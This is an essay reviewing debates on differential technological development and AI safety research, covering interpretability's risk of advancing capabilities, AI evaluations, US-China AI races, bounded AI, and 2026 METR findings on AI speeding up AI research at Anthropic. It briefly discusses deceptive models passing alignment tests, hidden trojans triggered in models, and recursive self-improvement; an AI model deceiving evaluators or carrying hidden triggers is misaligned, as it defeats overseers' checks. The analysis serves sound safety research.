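One response in the February post was to improve the people who might discover or use the information. Michael Aird and Shovelain developed that idea in July in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (2020). They argue that the same knowledge can help or harm depending on who receives it. Their "actors" include people, companies, governments and humanity as a whole.

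They use all three words in special senses. Benevolence is how well an actor's values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Intelligence is anything intellectual that helps an actor make and carry out plans, including factual knowledge as well as reasoning. Power is the other means of carrying out plans, such as money, political office, charm and physical force.

Making an actor more benevolent is very rarely harmful, and does more good if the actor is also intelligent and powerful. Greater intelligence helps a well-meaning actor and may help a misguided one see its mistake, but it can be harmful if the actor's benevolence is below some threshold. Greater power is riskier still, because an actor with good intentions and a bad plan will carry out the plan faster. Aird and Shovelain note that money can be an exception, because an organisation can use it to hire researchers who improve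 its plans.

For example, they think teaching policymakers about emerging technologies may be good if those policymakers want to benefit all countries and generations, and bad if they are nationalistic or short-sighted. The threshold also depends on the kind of knowledge. It might be safe for a self-interested military to learn more about which global problems matter most, but not more about biotechnology. Aird and Shovelain don't try to specify exactly where the thresholds lie.

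A commenter pointed out that incentives can have more influence than morality, especially in large organisations. Aird replied that he would count incentives under benevolence, but admitted that this wasn't "a super clean fit". Judging whether an AI company's staff mean well isn't enough, because even well-meaning staff may be under commercial pressure to publish or release something dangerous.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, raised the more basic concern that people tend to think of power as something its owner can use for any purpose, when many resources are much more useful for some purposes than for others. Scientists gain prestige by following strict rules on reproducible research, but those rules also make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote false results. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, can gain a lot of influence over donors, but it couldn't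 send most of them to a charity that had failed in good trials. Shulman therefore gave special weight to tools that favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting. Stefan Schubert, another researcher, concluded that people could build institutions that help anyone to do good, instead of or as well as giving power to those who seem wise and kind.

Aird agreed that the point was important but argued that the framework technically covered it, because it defines power by how much a resource helps an actor with their own plans. He added two footnotes and moved a third into the main text, where it now explains that the threshold for power depends on the kind of power. He also conceded that it may often be better to look directly at the tool than at the people who receive it.

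That concession matters most for published research. A funder can choose whom to pay, and a teacher can choose whom to teach, but someone who posts a method online can't choose who reads it. Aird similarly told another commenter that the harder it is to control how an idea spreads, the harder it is to keep it from malevolent actors. For open publication, then, it is useful to ask whether the method helps careful people more than reckless or hostile ones.

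### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

Whether people sort technologies, research or recipients, they have to predict effects, and Nielsen doubts that they can do this reliably for new technologies. He gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree, often because each side finds its own answer obvious:

- Nuclear forces that can retaliate after an attack could devastate another country, but their purpose is to deter attacks.
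- A missile shield protects a country, but also makes it less afraid of retaliation and so perhaps more willing to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might let companies and governments influence their thoughts.
- Vaccines save lives, but a country could make one for its own people as part of a biological weapons programme.
- Geoengineering might limit climate change, or might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it.

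Nielsen still thinks vaccines are protective on balance. He also finds many existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, easy to classify. His doubts concern the long-run effects of new technologies, which differential technological development is meant to address. He advises funders to reassess their choices regularly, get independent opinions from varied sources and study which past technologies turned out unexpectedly well or badly.

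Shovelain's definitions can accommodate the missile shield. It is a safety regulator for missiles, but it may not be unlocked in a world that relies on nuclear deterrence, in which case nobody should build it yet. People must already understand deterrence to reach that conclusion, because the definitions only help people organise what they know about a technology.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, takes the objection further. It responds to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The author accepts that people can often foresee a technology's immediate effects, but thinks its later effects quickly become radically uncertain. If nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would have been a black ball, and nobody could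 have known that when physicists developed it. The author adds that bans can stop the wrong people. If the United States or the United Nations banned a cheaper way of enriching uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would obey, and North Korea probably wouldn't.

The author's alternative is to draw many balls at once, assuming that every dangerous technology has an antidote. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one danger and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw two at a time, both come out together 1 time in 9, so the antidote arrives no later than the danger about 56 percent of the time. This rises to about 72 percent if they draw five at a time.

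A critic in the comments replied that an antidote doesn't protect anyone until people deploy it. A single group may need to use a dangerous technology only once, while the protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. The critic also thought that in many cases another 10,000 hours of research wouldn't change our best guess about whether a technology is protective, so we should act on that guess. Where we can't tell, the critic thought we should try to find out and avoid speeding up development in the meantime.

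The author answered that an antidote, properly defined, is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger even if both arrive together. If a virus costs an attacker $5 per infection, for example, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be a sufficient antidote. This definition rescues the argument about the urn, but assuming that every danger has an antidote then means assuming much more. The author put more weight on the political point that even governments that know the right policy often don't adopt it, as farm subsidies show. The author concluded that individuals should choose what to work on, since if some choose badly, others will have chosen differently.

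That works when people can survive and correct one another's mistakes. When a single mistake could be fatal, such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of independent decision-makers grows, as Critch's example shows. The author's distrust of governments is a better reason for caution about bans than for speeding up everything. The author does prefer funding beneficial technologies to banning dangerous ones, as Aird tentatively did.

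Uncertainty about the distant future also hinders some protective projects less than others. Shovelain notes that safety regulators are usually somewhat specialised for the capacities they control. An electrician can see that a fuse will prevent fires without knowing how electricity will change society. To choose a regulator for something nobody has built yet, people need at least a rough idea of how it will work and how it could go wrong.

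## 2023 to 2026: interpretability, AI races and faster AI research

To work out how an AI model might go wrong, people need to understand how it works. People can explain little about why AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chose a move, except that it rated the move highly. Interpretability researchers study how AI models work inside so that people can follow the models' reasoning. Some simply change a model's inputs and see which changes affect its output most, while others trace the computation itself.

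Many people consider interpretability research essential for safety. In July 2023, Elliot McKernon wrote up Shovelain's concerns about it for Convergence Analysis in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon, 2023). People can improve a model more easily once they understand it, and more powerful AI brings more existential risk. Interpretability research can therefore leak, in the 2015 paper's sense, even when everyone doing it cares only about safety.

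### How much does interpretability leak?

McKernon and Shovelain's first example is a paper by the AI company DeepMind about its Chinchilla model. DeepMind found a new relationship between the computing power used to train a model and the best size for that model, and used it to train a model that outperformed its competitors. Other companies could apply the same finding. But many people would call this capabilities research from the start, since its obvious use was to train better models. Few would dispute that understanding models helps people improve them, and the example supports that claim, but it doesn't show that safety research has had this effect.

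Their other example is better evidence. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had studied induction heads, the parts of a language model that detect a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. Two later papers on AI capabilities cited this work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. McKernon takes the example from a post by Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author on whether to publish such research.

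This was a real leak, but nobody has estimated its size. The two papers may have added little, or the researchers might have had the same ideas a few months later without Anthropic's help. Applying the 2015 test would also require estimating how much safety research the work on induction heads produced. If that work produced 20 units of safety research and contributed 1 unit of AGI research through the two papers, it would still pass at a required ratio of 10 to 1.

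Estimates of the leak also depend on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, defines it broadly enough to include the informal analysis that developers do when they try to improve a model. By that definition, interpretability has clearly raised capabilities. The essay calls on researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, the path that worries Shovelain and McKernon. Some safety researchers think that work on making models transparent has so far added almost nothing to capabilities. The two views are compatible if developers learn a lot from everyday analysis and little from the specialist field. A safety funder mostly influences the specialist field, because developers will analyse their own models anyway.

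Shovelain and McKernon are most worried about AI systems that can interpret themselves. By 2023 people had already used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to explain individual neurons in the much older GPT-2. A model that could explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself quickly. A commenter on the post agreed, saw this as a clear route to automating AI research, and thought it might be unavoidable.

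### Choosing topics and sharing results

The post ranks some kinds of interpretability research by risk. Studying an AI's values is much safer than studying its plans, because developers can use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. Explanations for humans are much safer than explanations for AIs. Very narrow studies, such as a detailed account of how one small network does modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face), are also fairly safe, although general techniques from them may have unforeseen uses.

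These rankings are based more on what a project might leak than on what it might contribute to safety. A team that wants to catch a model planning to deceive its developers has to study the model's plans, so the riskier topic may also be the more useful one. It is also hard to share a method with humans but not AIs, since a developer can usually give an AI system a method published for human readers.

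McKernon and Shovelain treat symbol grounding, roughly the link between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for, as an ambiguous case. It could help people convey human values to an AI, but it might also remove a limit on what AI can do. The commenter was more favourable, arguing that a more capable system built on clear symbols might still be easier to control than a weaker one that nobody understands. This disagreement is about the 2015 model itself, which counts every advance towards AGI as equally harmful.

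The post offers researchers three options. They can move to a safety topic with no use in capabilities research, choose a safer topic within interpretability, or continue with care. Continuing with care means keeping up with the ways interpretability research can raise capabilities, calling for caution in public, and sharing some results only with selected people. McKernon compares this, with reservations, to keeping smallpox samples in a few very secure laboratories in case scientists need them.

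If cautious researchers leave the field, commercial researchers may do the same work with less care. Shovelain and McKernon accept this but suspect that commercial researchers vastly outnumber the others, so the field would change little, while those who left could do a lot of good elsewhere. But the departure of such a small group would also prevent little leakage. For example, if 5 of every 100 interpretability researchers are there for safety and produce a proportionate share of the leakage, their leaving prevents only about 5 percent of it. The case for leaving then depends mainly on how much more they could achieve in another field.

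They also accept that interpretability becomes more valuable, and less dangerous, if someone is going to deploy extremely powerful AI regardless. People would then need to know what the system was doing and why, and it might be too late to worry about side effects on capabilities. In the 2015 model's terms, some interpretability research is part of the safety research that people must finish before AGI arrives. Postponing it reduces leakage but leaves less time for any steps that researchers have to take one after another.

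Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI whom the post quotes, expected interpretability to produce serious gains in capabilities "before it saves us". He still supported the field, but advised researchers to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance capabilities.

### The cost of holding back

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. In October 2023, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* replied sharply to Shovelain and McKernon's advice, quoting it as an example of "alignment withdrawal", in which safety researchers avoid topics or hide results for fear of speeding up AI. Unlike a government ban, which applies to everyone, individual withdrawal slows only the people who already care about the danger.

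The author expects this to make safety research worse, because researchers will talk less freely and the people building the most advanced systems won't see their results. Anyone who works out how to build a safe general intelligence will also learn something about building a general intelligence, so avoiding every topic that could also advance AI capabilities may mean avoiding the topics most likely to succeed. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private by default. The author quotes a later remark that the institute had been too cautious and had lacked the evidence to justify its caution.

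Shovelain and McKernon's advice is milder than this objection suggests, since one of their three options is to carry on with care. The objection still matters because secrecy can also reduce safety research, which a leakage estimate can miss. If an open project would yield 10 units of safety research and leak 1 unit of AGI research, its friendliness ratio would be 10. If secrecy cut the safety research to 6 units and the leak to 0.8, the ratio would fall to 7.5. Secrecy improves the ratio only if it cuts the leak by a larger proportion than it cuts the safety research.

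A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* preferred to decide case by case whether to share ideas. When others will have to discover an idea on the way to AGI, the commenter often waits for someone else to publish it before discussing the safety work that depends on it. That delays the safety work but avoids speeding up anyone else. The commenter finds these decisions stressful and never knows whether they are right, but considers them far better than a blanket policy. The post's author answered that people should stop thinking about timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk. Another reply pointed out that timelines matter because they determine how long people have for safety research, which is also the only reason they matter in the 2015 model.

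The debate over interpretability's benefits has continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that it offers a realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* casts doubt on this claim, which its author used to believe. How much leakage people should accept depends partly on how much interpretability helps. If it yields half as much safety research as its supporters hope, the same leak is twice as large relative to that research.

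### Measuring a leak

Researchers could measure part of the leakage by applying a safety method to a model, then testing both its safety and its general ability. For example, suppose a method helps people detect trojans, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. With the method, people find 80 percent of trojans instead of 60 percent. If the model's accuracy on general tasks stays at 70 percent, the researchers have found no leak. If accuracy rises to 75 percent, the method has also made the model more capable.

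In that case the safety gain may be smaller than it looks. If ordinary capabilities research that improves models by 5 points usually also raises their trojan test scores by 15 points, it would have produced 15 of the method's 20 points anyway, and the method adds only 5.

Such an experiment can't detect every leak. The leak from Anthropic's study of induction heads came later, when other people built on the study, so the scores of the models it examined could have stayed the same. To estimate such leaks, someone would have to follow citations and ask capabilities researchers what they would have done without the earlier work, as Hobbhahn and his co-author began to do.

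Testing AI systems can also help developers make them more capable. In May 2023 McKernon wrote another post from Shovelain's ideas, *Improving the safety of AI evals* (McKernon, 2023), about evaluations of what AI systems can do and whether they are safe. Developers can use a test as a target and improve their model until it scores well. People who design tests for dangerous abilities also have to think about how a model could acquire them, and AI companies may use what the designers learn.

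Much of the post's advice is about order. Evaluators should test a model's alignment before its capabilities, and learn what they can from cooperative models before testing hostile ones. They should also not use up good tests early, because a model may learn from a test and then pass it without being safe. The main weakness of this order is that it relies on the alignment test being accurate. McKernon and Shovelain warn that a deceptive model may pass an alignment test that an honest but misaligned one fails, and evaluators would then go on to the riskier tests with false confidence.

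### Races between countries and companies

Safety researchers can slow their own leaks, but governments and companies have far more influence on the pace of AI. Mateusz Bagiński examined one source of pressure in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (Bagiński, 2025), written for Convergence Analysis. He outlined the argument himself and worked out many of the details in conversation with Shovelain.

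Some American commentators want the United States to reach very powerful AI before China, so that American values dominate the future. Bagiński thinks an American project with this aim could provoke a Chinese one, and that both countries would then cut corners on safety. In the earlier illustration of the 2015 model, a venture that leaked nothing had to produce more than 80 units of safety research a year. If a race raised AGI research outside the venture from 10 units a year to 15 and cut outside safety research from 20 to 10, the venture would have to produce more than 140.

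Supporters of racing often answer that China will race whatever the United States does. Bostrom described the same reasoning, in which each country treats the harm as unavoidable. Bagiński found that, as of early 2025, China's government had stated no clear view on seeking AI that could dominate the world, and seemed more interested in specific uses. An American programme might therefore start the race that its supporters believe is already under way. His evidence about China's intentions could soon be out of date, but he also doubts the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A smaller lead might only produce a long and dangerous standoff. He recommends reducing the competition and giving each side ways to check that the other keeps its commitments.

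Two months earlier, in *Bounded AI might be viable* (Bagiński, 2025), he had considered what to do if people can neither slow AI nor solve alignment in time. Most of the ideas are his, and Shovelain helped him think them through. Bagiński suggests building systems that are very capable in one field but lack the abilities that would make them dangerous outside it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. If such systems delivered most of the benefits people expect from superintelligence, companies would have less reason to race towards AGI.

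That would put the safer technology first, as Bostrom advised, but it works only if people don't go on to build the more dangerous kind. A commenter pointed out that many groups will eventually be able to build it, even if the leading companies don't. Bagiński replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI they already use, so widespread use of bounded systems might change that view. His proposal also can do little to speed up safety research. He rules out automating alignment research as a whole, because people understand it too poorly to set safe limits, and allows bounded systems only for the parts that people can check.

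Shovelain made a similar judgement about Anthropic in a comment on LessWrong. He wrote that the company's contribution to safety, compared with a world without it, probably doesn't offset its contribution to the AI race. He thought it could spend 30 percent of its funds on safety research without troubling its investors much, if it presented this well. His view conflicts with the claim in *I Would Have Solved Alignment* that people who care about the danger should stay at the leading companies. The disagreement depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If rivals would have moved just as fast, the company adds little to the race, and even a modest gain in safety would outweigh that. Shovelain doesn't estimate the size of Anthropic's effect on safety or on the race.

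### When AI speeds up AI research

The post on arms races was still the latest on Shovelain's LessWrong profile in March 2026. Since then, evidence has appeared against the 2015 model's assumptions that research rates stay fairly constant and that a safety venture and the outside world don't affect each other's rates.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

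The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. The table applies these figures to the 2015 illustration, assuming that all outside AGI research sped up by the same factor while outside safety research stayed at 20 units a year.

| Speed of outside AGI research | Years until 200 units are complete | Safety research a venture must exceed each year |
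|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 20 | 80 |
| 1.1 | 18.2 | 90 |
| 1.4 | 14.3 | 120 |
| 2 | 10 | 180 |
| 2.9 | 6.9 | 270 |

If AI doubled the speed of safety research too, including the venture's own, everything would take half as long and the order would stay the same, but AI may not speed up safety research that much. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that nobody knows how well it applies to more complex work. Some safety research, such as finding a known kind of flaw, has clear answers. It is harder to check a judgment about whether a model's values are good, so AI may speed up that work less, and it may not speed up negotiating an agreement between countries at all.

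The two research rates also affect each other. A safety result can make AI products more profitable. It can also make AI systems better research assistants, and every company that uses them may then work faster.

Research may also keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, could be less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear. Even slower acceleration would change the 2015 calculation. If outside AGI research started at 10 units a year and doubled every year, the world would complete 200 units in about 4.3 years, compared with 20 years at a steady rate.

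In a comment about the ratio arguments, Shovelain had already suggested extending the model by looking at higher-order derivatives on the map of distances to friendly and unfriendly AI. This means studying how the rates of progress change. He didn't work out an example in the comment.

In another comment, he gave a rule for deciding how much to prepare for AGI arriving in different years. The weight for each year is the chance that AGI arrives then, multiplied by the difference a person could make to alignment by that time. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2028 and a 10 percent chance in 2035, and a researcher could contribute 1 unit by 2028 or 5 units by 2035. The weights are 0.3 and 0.5, so preparing for 2035 deserves priority. If faster AI research raises the chance for 2028 to 60 percent, its weight rises to 0.6 and preparing for 2028 takes priority. Shovelain called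 the rule a first approximation, partly because work for one date often helps with another.

Both methods need good estimates of how fast research is moving, which outsiders have trouble getting. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. Shovelain and McKernon recommend this kind of selective sharing, although it also protects the company's commercial lead. The redactions leave other people unable to check how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

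Companies may also misjudge their own position. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
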